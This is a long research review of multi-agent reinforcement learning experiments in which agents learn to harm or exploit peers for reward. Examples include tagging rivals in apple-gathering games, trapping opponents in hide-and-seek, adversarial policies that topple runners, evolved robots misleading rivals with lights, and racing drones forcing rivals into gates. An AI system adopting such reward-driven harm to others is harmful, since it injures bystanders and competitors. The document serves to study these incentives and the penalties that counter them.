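Removing another agent is more useful when agents compete. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a game called Gathering. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks up, and the apple reappears after a delay. Agents can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits "tag" a rival, removing it from the game for a fixed time. Tagging doesn't directly affect either agent's score, but it harms the tagged agent in the sense that the agent can't act, and so can't collect apples, until it returns.

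Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to reappear and how long time-outs lasted. After 40 million training steps, they counted how often the agents fired while both were in play. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or time-outs were long, and were less aggressive otherwise.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose one apple appears every 10 steps and the two agents share the apples equally, so each collects 0.05 apples per step. If tagging the rival takes 5 steps, the agent gives up 0.25 apples. With the rival out for 25 steps, it collects an extra 1.25, for a net gain of 1 apple. If the rival were out for only 5 steps, the agent would collect an extra 0.25 and break even. Now suppose apples are so plentiful that each agent collects one every 2 steps whether or not the other is there. An agent that tags its rival then gives up 2.5 apples and gains nothing. Leibo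 and colleagues give the same explanation for the peaceful behaviour they saw when apples reappeared faster than one agent could collect them.

The firing rate is an imperfect measure of aggression. An agent waiting for the next apple has little else to do, so it loses almost nothing if it fires and misses. Some of the extra firing under scarcity may therefore come from idle time, as well as from the greater benefit of removing the rival.

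The agents' design also affected how often they attacked. Those with a higher discount factor attacked more, probably because the benefit of tagging comes later, once the rival has gone. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience attacked less, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience helps more with dodging than with aiming. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a plain-language account of the work, reports that this was true at every level of scarcity. Tagging is harder to learn than collecting apples, because an agent has to aim at its rival to tag it but can collect apples while almost ignoring it. In another game, where two wolves earned more by hunting together, cooperation was the harder skill, and larger networks made agents more cooperative. Greater ability therefore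 seems to help agents learn whichever behaviour is both profitable and difficult.

Retaliation did not prevent the attacks. Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive and peaceful policies against one another and found that, in most cases where the game was a social dilemma, it was a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent did better by attacking, whatever the other did, but both would have done better if neither had attacked. Two aggressive agents took turns tagging each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had. The risk of being attacked therefore gave agents a reason to attack, in addition to the apples they could gain.

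### Excluding others from a shared stock

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve agents in a larger grid where apples could run out. At each step, an empty spot had a 10% chance of growing a new apple if more than four apples were nearby, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and 0% with none. An area picked clean stayed bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. One hit from a beam removed an agent for 25 steps, again with no direct effect on anyone's score.

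Behaviour passed through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful, and the agents quickly learned not to tag because it brought no benefit. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the grid, and at the worst point collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From around episode 1,500, agents learned that tagging a rival when apples were very scarce left more for themselves. They gradually learned to tag when apples were more plentiful too.

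The order of events matters for safety testing because an evaluator who examined these agents after 500 episodes would have found them becoming more peaceful with training. The reward function did not change after that, but the agents' own harvesting made apples scarce, so an agent could gain reward by removing others.

Tagging also increased the group's total harvest. With fewer agents in play, the apples could grow back, and the average return recovered to slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. A designer who monitored only the average return would have seen an improvement while agents spent more and more time out of the game.

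In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It learned to drive the others out of one area, which it then harvested sustainably. The other eleven generally exhausted the rest of the grid. The tagging agent moved over a smaller area than the others and earned more.

When all twelve agents could tag, walled regions with a single entrance were easier to defend and led to much less equal returns. On one such map, the first agent to learn to keep others out had only a temporary advantage. On another, where one region grew apples faster than the rest, the others never caught up. The first agent to learn gained no lasting advantage on maps with several entrances or no walls.

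Perolat and colleagues also tested groups that combined tagging and non-tagging policies. Late in training, an agent earned more by tagging no matter how many of the others tagged, so the only stable outcome was for all twelve to tag, even though the group would have collected the most if only five had.

More recent measurements of a similar game, Harvest, also show that aggression increases an agent's reward. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives approximate payoffs per step for two agents that can each either stun the other and harvest freely or leave the other alone and wait for apples to regrow.

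| Agent's behaviour | Return if the other is restrained | Return if the other stuns |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| Stuns and harvests freely | 0.9 | 0.06 |

Stunning triples an agent's return if the other agent is restrained, and is still the better choice if the other agent stuns too. Two restrained agents earn a combined 0.6, whereas a lone aggressor and its victim earn a combined 0.89. Rewarding both agents for their combined score would therefore favour the arrangement in which one of them spends most of its time stunned. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stunning, because the aggressive policy also harvests more.

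*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) provides a possible counterexample from CleanUp, a game in which agents have to clean a river before apples will grow. Zapping tended to fall during training and settled at 50 to 100 zaps per episode. The decline is weak evidence against the results from Gathering and the commons game, where a hit takes the rival out of play. A zap in this version of CleanUp only moves its victim to another random starting place, so the attacker gains much less than from a 25-step time-out. The paper's title also suggests that the training promoted fairness. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses Gathering, with a 25-step time-out after two hits, but a language model writes the policies, so the study does not test what reward training produces.

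### Sanctions by other agents

Tagging spread in the main commons experiment even though every agent could tag back. The design made lasting retaliation almost impossible. A tagged agent could do nothing for 25 steps. The networks had no memory of earlier events, and every other player appeared in the same red, so an agent could not recognise its attacker and taggers could not develop a bad reputation.

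Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, added a record of past conduct to Harvest. Each agent has an opinion of every other agent, between −1 and 1. This opinion rises when it sees the other agent do something that a fixed rule counts as prosocial, and falls when the rule counts the action as antisocial. Agents then gossip by averaging their opinions with those of others within a set distance. An agent's reputation is the population's average opinion of it over recent observations, and this affects the agent's reward. Wu and Silva report that spreading reputations through gossip increased the rewards from the game itself and made behaviour more peaceful and sustainable.

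This restraint comes from a change to the reward. The designers decide which acts count as antisocial, and a bad reputation affects the agent's reward even if no other agent responds to it. The system in effect penalises harm only when someone witnesses it, because an unseen attack leaves the attacker's reputation unchanged. That could be a serious gap in a building with many empty corridors.

Sanctions between agents are harder to establish, because the punisher loses reward immediately while the whole group shares the benefit. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, found that giving standard learning agents a way to punish often failed to produce cooperation. Some earlier methods tried to solve this by rewarding agents for punishing. In a coin-collecting game, agents trained with one such method ended up punishing every action and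 never learned to collect coins.

Tang and colleagues built punishment into the algorithm instead. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce its own reward. It then penalises actions that the network rates as harmful, more heavily for worse ones, and loses some of its own reward each time. It punishes less often if earlier penalties have not reduced the harmful behaviour.

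The simplest test was a game with five players, each of whom could put 1 point into a common pool. The game tripled the pool and divided it equally, so a player who contributed a point got back only 0.6 of it, a loss of 0.4. If each of the other four players fined a non-contributor δ points, contributing would be the better choice once δ exceeded 0.1, because the total fine of 4δ would then exceed the 0.4 loss. Simulated agents needed larger fines than this. With fines of 0.2, they all learned to contribute only if punishers gave up little to impose the fines. Fines of at least 0.3 worked at every level of punisher loss tested. A fine just large enough for an ideal agent may therefore be too small for one that is still learning.

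The coin-collecting game is a closer test of whether agents harm a peer. An agent earns 1 point for any coin, but if it takes one of the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2 points. Tang and colleagues set the maximum fine at 1.1, just above what the offender could gain. Agents learned to leave each other's coins alone, and their combined score reached 24.6. The score was almost zero when punishments were based on the output of an untrained network, so the result depended on recognising harm correctly.

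This may not apply to removal, for two reasons. First, none of these games let an agent disable a rival, and a disabled agent may be unable to punish anyone. Second, an agent using this method punishes less when the other agent doesn't respond, which preserves the punisher's reward but means a persistent aggressor faces little punishment. In tests against an agent programmed always to defect, punishment became less frequent over time.

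### From a grid to a robot's body

Grid worlds are good for isolating incentives. Leibo and colleagues could make apples scarcer and change nothing else, so they could attribute the increase in firing to scarcity. The rewards were fully known and included none for hurting a rival. These experiments are strong evidence that agents can learn to remove rivals from an ordinary task reward alone, at least where removal is easy and brings a large reward.

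These grid-world experiments are much weaker evidence about whether a robot would discover how to harm others. In Gathering and the commons game, the beam is one of eight actions, so an agent choosing actions at random fires it about once every eight steps. In the grid with the cat, the robot can cause an injury by moving one cell. Because the designers reduced a complicated physical act to a single action, these agents hardly had to find a long harmful sequence by chance. Even so, agents with smaller networks attacked less, probably because aiming the beam was difficult. Firing the beam also carries none of the physical risks of a collision, so an attack that increases reward in a grid might not do so for a robot.

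Bodies can lean on each other, block doors and absorb impacts, but these grids give an agent almost no way to gain from any of that. A lack of harmful use in the grids is therefore no evidence that a robot with a body would avoid it.

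## Physical contests and evolved populations in simulation

In a physics simulator, agents have bodies with weight and joints, so they can push, trip and lean on each other. Researchers have mostly used these simulators to stage contests and see how complicated the learned skills become, and few were asking whether agents harm their peers. The meaning of a fall depends on the contest's rules. Knocking the rival over wins a sumo match, so an agent that does it has only learned its task, but an agent that does it in a race to a line has learned to use harm as a means of winning. If bodies pass through each other, no agent can knock another over.

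### Wrestling, blocking and running to a line

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained pairs of agents in four games. They used self-play, in which agents train against current or earlier versions of themselves and their opponents. Some agents had a four-legged "ant" body, and others had a humanoid body with 17 powered joints.

| Game | How an agent wins | Knocking the rival over |
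|---|---|---|
| Sumo | Knocks the rival down or pushes it out of the ring | The task itself |
| Run to Goal | Reaches the far side first | A possible means |
| You Shall Not Pass | The runner reaches the far side, or the blocker prevents it and stays standing | A possible means |
| Kick and Defend | The kicker scores, or the defender prevents it | A possible means |

Agents gained 1,000 points for a win and lost 1,000 for a defeat. For roughly the first 10–15% of training, they also received points at every step for basic skills such as walking and standing. This extra reward, which included a very small penalty for impacts on the agent's own body, faded to zero, after which only the result of the game counted. Agents never lost points for how hard they hit their rival.

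In sumo, the humanoids learned a stable fighting stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In another training run, one wrestler charged and the other tried to fool it by stepping aside at the edge of the ring. This is weak evidence about instrumental harm, because the designers made toppling the rival the goal. Not fighting would have led to a draw, which carried the same penalty as a defeat. The result shows that reward training can teach agents to knock over an opponent that resists, which the grid-world experiments could not test. The same applies to *Learning cooperative behaviours in adversarial multi-agent systems* (2023), in which two four-legged agents team up to push a third off a square platform, and to the sumo matches in *CompetEvo* (2024), in which the agents' bodies evolve along with their tactics.

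Run to Goal is more informative because the ants learned to block their opponents and topple them with their legs, even though the only way to win was to reach the far side first. Suppose two ants are evenly matched, so each averages 0 points by running. If an ant that stops to attack topples its rival 60% of the time and then wins, but loses the race whenever the attack fails, attacking is worth 200 points on average. By the inequality from the corridor example, a penalty for toppling the rival would have to exceed about 333 points to make running the better choice. A delivery robot would have less to gain from attacking than an ant, because it loses nothing when other robots reach their destinations.

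The humanoids played Run to Goal under the same rules, but they mostly avoided each other and ran. They sometimes collided hard and then tried to recover. They probably avoided each other because a humanoid falls over easily, so attacking is risky for the attacker too. Bansal and colleagues note that a humanoid moving at random can't stay upright, while an ant moving at random may still be a good opponent in a small ring. If this explanation is right, whether agents with the same reward attack or avoid each other can depend on how stable their bodies are.

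Bansal and colleagues identified these tactics by watching the agents but did not count them, and different training runs often produced different behaviour. Their results show that ants can learn to topple a rival in order to win, but not how often they do it or how much it adds to their return.

### What hide-and-seek players could do to each other

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained teams of one to three hiders against teams of one to three seekers. After a preparation period in which only the hiders could move, the hiders earned 1 point per step if they were all out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The reward did not depend directly on what the agents did with the boxes and ramps scattered around the area.

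The game is best understood as a study of affordances, the actions that an agent's body and surroundings make available. The spherical agents could move, grab and lock. Grabbing attached an agent to the nearest object, and locking fixed an object in place so that only the team that locked it could release it. Baker and colleagues describe both actions as working on objects, which they list separately from agents, so an agent could not grab or lock another agent. The climbing they describe was also onto objects (ramps and boxes), but agents could push each other.

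After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and within 10 million more the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. By 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, so the hiders began locking every box before building their shelters. Much of this competition involved denying objects to the other team, which reduced that team's reward without physically harming its agents.

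In less varied versions of hide-and-seek, hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields. A hider would have gained nothing by standing behind a visible teammate, because the whole team lost the point if a seeker saw any hider. The absence of this behaviour is therefore not evidence that agents would avoid using each other as shields if each were rewarded separately.

A less well-known variant in the paper's appendix is much more relevant to the question. Three hiders had to protect 50 food pellets from two seekers. The seekers earned 3 points for each pellet they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. The hiders had the first 100 of the 200 steps to prepare while the seekers could not move. For the last 60 steps the hiders could not move, so they needed a barrier that would work without them.

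Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. After about 70 billion training samples, the hiders had learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner and trap them there with two long boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box to start the trap without blocking its teammates' way out. Baker and colleagues write that this behaviour was "completely surprising to us".

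This is removal, because the reward depended only on food and the hiders confined the seekers to protect it. Trapping the seekers was probably also easier than enclosing the food, which was spread over a square two-thirds as wide as the area. In a related game, hiders learned to build a fort around the food when its region was one-fifth of the area's width, but at one-quarter they ignored the food and protected only themselves.

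The hiders also lost 1 point whenever they were too close to a wall after the preparation phase. The designers added this penalty to keep them near the food. Without it, the hiders discovered the trap in half as many samples, and one of them stayed inside with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, learning took twice as long as in the original version. The hiders then stayed near the centre and still trapped the seekers, using a long box to push them towards the corner.

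The rules made trapping unusually easy, since the seekers could not resist or move away. The two teams also had directly opposed rewards, so the hiders could avoid losing points only by making the seekers fail. The experiment shows that agents can learn to work together to confine their rivals, but agents with unrelated tasks would have less to gain from doing so.

### Beating a rival without touching it

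In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained new opponents, called adversaries, against agents that Bansal and colleagues had already trained. These older agents, called victims, kept their policies fixed. At the end of each game, an adversary gained reward for winning and lost reward for losing or drawing, with no separate reward or penalty for contact. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims.

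In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary had to stop a humanoid runner from reaching the finish line. It lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, yet the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position.

| Blocker | Wins when the runner sees it | Wins when the runner can't see it |
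|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The runner did worse when it couldn't see a normal blocker, but being unable to see the adversary protected it almost completely. The adversary used the same policy whether or not the runner could see it, so it must have been winning through what the runner observed. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to defeat the runner.

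This is instrumental harm if we count a fall as harm, because the adversary wins by stopping the runner. A penalty for collisions would not have detected it. The scoring rules also mattered. Bansal and colleagues gave a blocker no points if it had fallen by the end, even if it had stopped the runner, but Gleave and colleagues counted that as a win. They also changed the rules of humanoid sumo so that a wrestler could win when its rival fell without being touched. Falling still meant defeat in sumo, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two.

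Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. When they trained a new adversary against the improved runner, it won at least as often as the first one had, but did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The reward was the same in both rounds. The first adversary had avoided contact because it had an easier way to win, which no longer worked against the retrained runner.

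These adversaries all trained against a single policy that couldn't adapt, which made its weaknesses easier to find. Gleave and colleagues point out that engineers usually test a safety-critical system and then freeze it, so a robot could meet fixed policies in ordinary use. It might well learn their weaknesses, but it would gain from exploiting those weaknesses only where another agent's failure helped its own task.

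### Real and simulated robots in contact sports

Recent work applies similar methods to simulated versions of real robots. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), two Unitree G1 humanoids box in a 10-metre square arena. Blows to the opponent's torso or head reduce its hit points, and the robot with more hit points left at the end wins. The reward also includes a small penalty for collisions between parts of the robot's own body.

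*RoboStriker* (2026) treats boxing as a zero-sum game, in which one robot gains exactly what the other loses, and reports running the learned policies on real humanoids. Training directly on joint commands led to physical collapse before any fighting tactics developed. The researchers therefore first taught the system a set of existing boxing movements, then trained it through self-play to choose among them. The work shows that a learned fighting policy can carry over from simulation to hardware, but it is poor evidence that a humanoid would discover fighting for itself, because the designers supplied both the reason to hit and the movements.

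In football, obstructing a rival can help a robot score. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025), during training with two four-legged attackers against one defender, one attacker learned to block the defender's path so that its teammate could move behind them and pass the ball forward. The blocking attacker then received the pass and scored. Blocking may not need a collision, because standing in the way can be enough. The games on real robots were one against one, and their tactics included bouncing the ball off a wall into the goal.

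Robots can also gain from a peer's body by standing on it or bracing against it, but there is much less evidence about this than about fighting. *Co-jump* (2026) uses multi-agent reinforcement learning for cooperative jumping by four-legged robots. Its designers set the joint task, so it can't show whether a robot would climb on a peer that had no part in the task. A clearer test would reward one robot for reaching a high shelf, place an unrelated robot beneath the shelf, and record whether the first robot climbed on the second and what damage this caused. The inert-body condition of the four-condition test would show whether the climber treated its peer differently from an object it could stand on.

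### Prey that hide in a crowd

The clearest measured case of agents gaining from each other's presence involves no contact between them. Hahn, Phan and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated prey to avoid a predator. Each prey earned 1 point per step survived and lost 1,000 points when the predator caught it. The prey were not directly rewarded for staying close to each other, but they learned to form flocks.

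The benefit came from how the predator chose its target. If several prey were within a certain distance, it picked one at random and followed it for a while. Otherwise it went for the nearest one. The prey could not physically shelter behind one another, because they could pass through each other and their bodies could not block the predator.

Suppose the predator is about to chase prey A while prey B is out of range. If A moves close to B, so that both are in range when the predator chooses its target, A's chance of being chosen falls from 100% to 50% and B's rises from 0 to 50%. Compared with a default in which A keeps away, this is harmful use, because A reduces its own risk by increasing B's by the same amount. But if the predator had been heading for B, A's arrival would have halved B's risk. Joining a flock can therefore harm or protect a neighbour, depending on which of them was in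 danger.

The prey would have been better off not flocking at all. Hahn and colleagues compared them with prey that simply turned away from the predator and ignored the other prey. These prey survived longer on average, and the predator caught fewer of them overall. Hahn and colleagues suggest that training got stuck on flocking because only one prey learned at a time. The program copied its policy to all the others after each episode, so the learner was always surrounded by prey that were already flocking. If it left the flock by itself, it was more likely to become the target.

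A follow-up by Hahn, Phan and colleagues, *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Swarms*, let each prey either flock or flee alone. For some sizes of the area, flocking was a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no prey could do better by changing its behaviour while the others kept theirs. Agents may therefore learn to rely on the bodies around them because it is dangerous to stop flocking while their peers continue, even when all of them would do better apart.

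### Stories from simulated evolution

Some of the most striking stories about agents that feed on each other come from simulated evolution. The program copies agents with random changes, and variants that reproduce more, or score better on a chosen measure, become more common. The agents do not learn from a reward after each action, as they would in reinforcement learning. These simulations can therefore show that a process that takes no account of harm to the victims finds ways to exploit them, but not how often reward training would find the same ways.

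*Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) describes PolyWorld, a simulated ecology dating from 1994. Its creatures gain energy by eating food or by killing and eating each other. Two creatures in the same place can produce offspring if both choose to mate. Attacking, eating and mating are three of the seven behaviours built into every creature, so cannibalism did not have to evolve from simpler movements.

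A well-known story about PolyWorld describes creatures that hardly moved, mated often and ate their young. This makes sense if birth takes less energy from the parents than the newborn's body contains. For example, if mating uses 2 units of energy and a newborn provides 10, eating it gains the parents 8. If the parents had to supply all 10 units, eating the newborn could at best return what they had supplied. The parents use their young as a source of energy and harm them to get it. But the story is an anecdote, and as usually told it doesn't include how many populations behaved this way or for how long.

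*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects similar accounts from the researchers involved. In Tierra, an artificial world that Tom Ray built in 1990, short computer programs competed to copy themselves. Some lost their own copying instructions and ran a neighbour's instead, which made them shorter and quicker to copy. Other programs then evolved to take processing time from these parasites. The parasites needed their neighbours, so they used them rather than removing them. Nobody had programmed these strategies, although the rules allowed one program to run another's code.

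The collection also describes experiments by Mitri and colleagues with small wheeled robots, both real and simulated, that evolved to find food and avoid poison. The robots could switch on a blue light. In some cases, after robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, their competitors evolved to show blue at the poison instead. The light drew rivals towards harm by misleading them, much as Gleave and colleagues' first adversary made a runner fall without touching it. In other experiments, some robots lit up at the food and then drove behind it, where others could not see the light. The evidence for this hiding behaviour is a personal communication. The collection was put together to record surprising outcomes, so we can't infer from the number of such stories how common the behaviour is.

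## Simulated and real racing

A racing agent wins by finishing first, which it can do by going faster or by slowing its rivals. The task doesn't require it to obstruct anyone, so harming a rival is only a means of winning, as in the Run to Goal game. Racing also brings the evidence closer to real machines, because two groups have flown their trained policies on real drones.

How much an agent gains from hindering a rival depends on the reward. An agent rewarded only for its own progress along the track gains nothing from a rival's crash unless the rival was in its way, but one rewarded for being ahead can gain by slowing the rival down as well as by speeding up.

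### A block that ended in a crash

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two drones together in simulation to race through a circuit of gates. Each drone had its own policy and was rewarded for being ahead. It could observe the other drone's position and velocity.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Passing a gate in the lead | +10 |
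| Passing a gate behind the rival | +5 |
| Completing a lap first | +50 |
| Crashing out of the race | −2 |
| Contact without crashing out, per step | −0.1 |

The drones also lost points for rotating fast. They earned no points directly for speed, overtaking or blocking, and were not penalised when their rival crashed.

This reward makes a rival's crash valuable. On a track with six gates, a drone that leads throughout a lap earns 110 points and one that trails throughout earns 30. Suppose the leader has a 60% chance of staying ahead for the whole lap and a 40% chance of trailing throughout. It can expect 78 points, but if its rival crashes at the start, it can collect the full 110. The crash is therefore worth 32 points to the leader, while five steps of contact would cost only half a point. A drone that is certain to trail has even more to gain. If every collision brought the rival down,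 ramming would pay as long as the attacker stayed in the air more than about 29% of the time. (These sums ignore discounting and the deduction for rotation.)

Pasumarti and colleagues flew the policies on real 32-gram drones without further training. In one race, the leading drone was only slightly ahead when it took a wide line into a gate, forcing the other drone to the outside and into the gate's frame. Pasumarti and colleagues describe this as a learned blocking manoeuvre. In a comparison flight where the rival had already crashed, the drone followed a safer path. If the leader flew wide because its rival was there, the crash counts as instrumental harm, even if the leader only needed the rival to stay behind.

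The policy also flew more slowly once its rival had crashed. On the six-gate track, it averaged 5.9 metres per second against a competitive rival and 5.3 against a crashed one. The difference was much larger at the final gate, 8.3 compared with 5.4. A drone with no rival left will get the higher gate points and the lap bonus as long as it keeps flying, so it has little reason to risk a crash by going fast.

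The slower flight shows that the policy adapts to a rival's crash, but not that it tries to cause one. Pasumarti and colleagues did not test for that or report how often blocking led to a crash. A further experiment could train a second pair of drones with soft gate frames, which would delay a drone that hit them but never end its race. If the leaders blocked just as often, they would be blocking to gain time, but if they blocked much less, the chance of eliminating the rival must have helped make blocking worthwhile.

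A drone can also cause a crash by accident. Pasumarti and colleagues raced their policy against one trained with a different reward, for progress and overtaking. That opponent performed badly in real flight, and its behaviour made their drone crash in all three races, twice when their drone had a clear lead. Their policy had never been trained against such an opponent. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries exploited the same weakness in simulated runners but, unlike this opponent, had trained against their victims.

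### Drones that could not see their rivals

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced up to eight drones at once in simulation and up to four in reality. Their 75-metre circuit had seven gates, and the real drones reached 22 metres per second. They compared five training methods, four of which differed mainly in the opponents a drone faced.

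| Training | Opponents during training | Average lap in mixed races |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | None | 4.93 s |
| Independent learning | Three others learning at the same time | 5.02 s |
| Fictitious self-play | Earlier versions of itself | 5.06 s |
| League play | Earlier versions of itself and a fixed pool of 20 others | 4.96 s |

In league play, the opponents were earlier versions of the drone's own policy three-quarters of the time. The rest of the time they came from the pool, which held four single-agent policies and sixteen from independent learning. The fifth method was league play with a simpler neural network, which received opponents' positions as a fixed-length list. These drones hit gates more often than they hit opponents, so giving a policy information about its rivals was not enough to make it safe.

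Geles and colleagues ran 64,000 simulated four-drone races, covering 1,000 combinations of policies with 64 starts each. Single-agent policies took first place most often but failed to finish most of their races. League-play policies finished the most races and were only 0.03 seconds per lap slower than single-agent policies. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that the single-agent policies might still be the better choice if only first place counted.

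In a separate test, each policy raced against copies of itself, with the number of drones rising from one to eight. The average crash rate was 23.30% for league play and 77.99% for single-agent policies. The single-agent policies could not observe opponents, so four copies flew the same racing line and had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate. They would have flown that line on an empty track too. Their crashes therefore don't show that drones trained only for speed will knock others out of the way, since a policy can't deliberately remove or use a rival it can't detect.

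The independent learners are more informative because they could see their rivals. Drones that had trained together almost never collided, since each had settled on a different line through the course. When four copies of one of these policies raced each other, they completed only about 60% of the course on average, compared with about 90% for fictitious self-play and league play. The drones had learned to avoid particular partners, and this did not carry over to others. A low collision rate among agents that trained together is therefore weak evidence that they would be safe around agents they had not trained with. League play carried over better, but its completion rate still fell to 56% with eight drones.

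### A penalty for flying close

Geles and colleagues trained drones by self-play with a reward that penalised flying close to an opponent or hitting one, so competition alone did not teach the drones to keep apart. They suggest that self-play can produce safe behaviour "without explicit safety constraints", which is correct if a constraint means a hard limit on actions, the kind a safety filter imposes.

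At each step, a drone gained points for its progress towards the next gate and for its place in the race, and lost points for rotating fast and for being close to an opponent. The proximity penalty applied when the nearest opponent was less than 20 centimetres away, and was

(0.01v + 1) × exp(−7(d − 0.1)/0.1)

where v is the drone's speed in metres per second and d is the distance to the opponent in metres. At 15 metres per second, the penalty is about 0.001 points per step at 20 centimetres, 0.035 at 15 centimetres and 1.15 at 10 centimetres, the distance that counts as a collision. Moving up one place in a four-drone race earned only 0.0025 points per step. Passing a rival at a distance of 15 centimetres therefore cost, in each step, as much as the higher place earned in 14 steps.

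A drone lost at least 1 more point for hitting another drone, and nine out of ten such collisions ended the episode for both. Holding first place forever instead of last is worth only 0.5 points at the discount factor of 0.985 that Geles and colleagues used, which is half the minimum collision penalty. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would also lose about 20 points of future progress if the collision ended its episode. A deliberate collision could still increase a drone's total reward if it cleared a badly blocked route, but the reward for gaining places could never make up for the penalty. The drones in the two-drone races, by contrast, could gain tens of points from a rival's crash.

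Geles and colleagues rewarded position much less and penalised collisions more, and also changed the opponents, the track and the neural networks, so the two studies don't show that racing against more opponents makes agents gentler. A fairer test would be to train league-play drones with the reward from the two-drone races and see whether they began to force each other into gates.

In a supplementary experiment, Geles and colleagues varied the coefficient that multiplies speed in the proximity penalty, which is 0.01 in the formula above, along with the speed-dependent part of the collision penalty. Lower values made the drones faster but more likely to crash, and higher values made them slower and safer. At the chosen value, they completed just over 89% of the course in races against copies of themselves. The experiment can't show how the drones would fly without a proximity penalty, because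 even a coefficient of zero would leave the "+ 1" in place and a drone would still lose points for getting close.

A drone can also disturb a rival without coming that close, because its propellers push air downwards. Geles and colleagues simulated this effect and tested it with two drones, one circling half a metre above the other. A lower drone trained with the simulated airflow learned to speed up and get out of the disturbed air. The proximity penalty applies only within 20 centimetres, so in a race a drone could disturb a rival from half a metre above without losing points. The test did not show whether a drone would learn to do this on purpose, because the upper drone could not observe the lower one.

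### Racing against a human champion

Geles and colleagues then raced real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. The table shows how much of the three-lap course each side completed on average before a collision ended its race.

| Race | League-play drones | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 100% | 100% |
| One drone against Schaepper | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 92% | 58% |
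| Four drones, no human | 91% | – |

Schaepper usually trailed and took greater risks to catch up, which often ended in a collision with a gate or a loss of control. He touched an autonomous drone in one of the five one-against-one races and in none of the four races against three drones. His crashes are therefore poor evidence that the drones attacked him. But he said that tightly packed drones were harder to anticipate and overtake, so their presence may have contributed to his mistakes.

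Geles and colleagues conclude that the drones kept consistent safety margins under pressure, whereas the human pilot took more risks. This result is tentative because it comes from nine races against one pilot. The drones also received every competitor's position and velocity from a motion-capture system, while Schaepper relied on the view from his drone's camera, so better information may explain some of the difference in safety.

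### Collision penalties in Gran Turismo

The best evidence on how penalties change a racer's treatment of rivals comes from Gran Turismo, a realistic driving game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, a program that the research lab Sony AI trained to compete with the world's best players. Human stewards judge these races and can penalise drivers who cause unacceptable collisions.

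GT Sophy earned its main reward for progress along the track. That reward alone did not teach the program to win. If the car ahead was fast enough, the program learned to follow it and collect points for progress without risking a crash. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a bonus for every metre the program gained on a nearby opponent, and deducted the same amount for every metre it lost. The bonus covered opponents from 40 metres ahead to 20 metres behind.

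The passing bonus depended only on distance, so GT Sophy could earn as much by shoving a car off the road as by overtaking it cleanly. If a car started 5 metres ahead of GT Sophy and ended up 15 metres behind, the program would earn the bonus for 20 metres either way. Wurman and colleagues used three penalties to discourage collisions.

| Penalty | When it applied | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | Every contact with another car, whoever was at fault | Fixed |
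| Rear-end | Hitting a car in front | Rose with the square of the difference in speed |
| Unsporting collision | Hitting a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or any collision in a bend unless a car hit GT Sophy from behind | Fixed |

The third penalty applied only on Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalties, GT Sophy became notably more aggressive. Test drivers and stewards judged these versions much too unsportsmanlike. The researchers compared the policies by counting "questionable collisions", a rough guide to what stewards might punish, averaged over ten seven-lap races per policy with four cars on each team.

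This is good evidence that the task reward alone did not produce acceptable driving. It is weaker evidence that GT Sophy hit cars in order to pass them, because an agent that is not penalised for collisions may also become careless. Removing the passing bonus as well as the penalties would help separate these explanations. If the number of collisions stayed the same, carelessness would be more likely.

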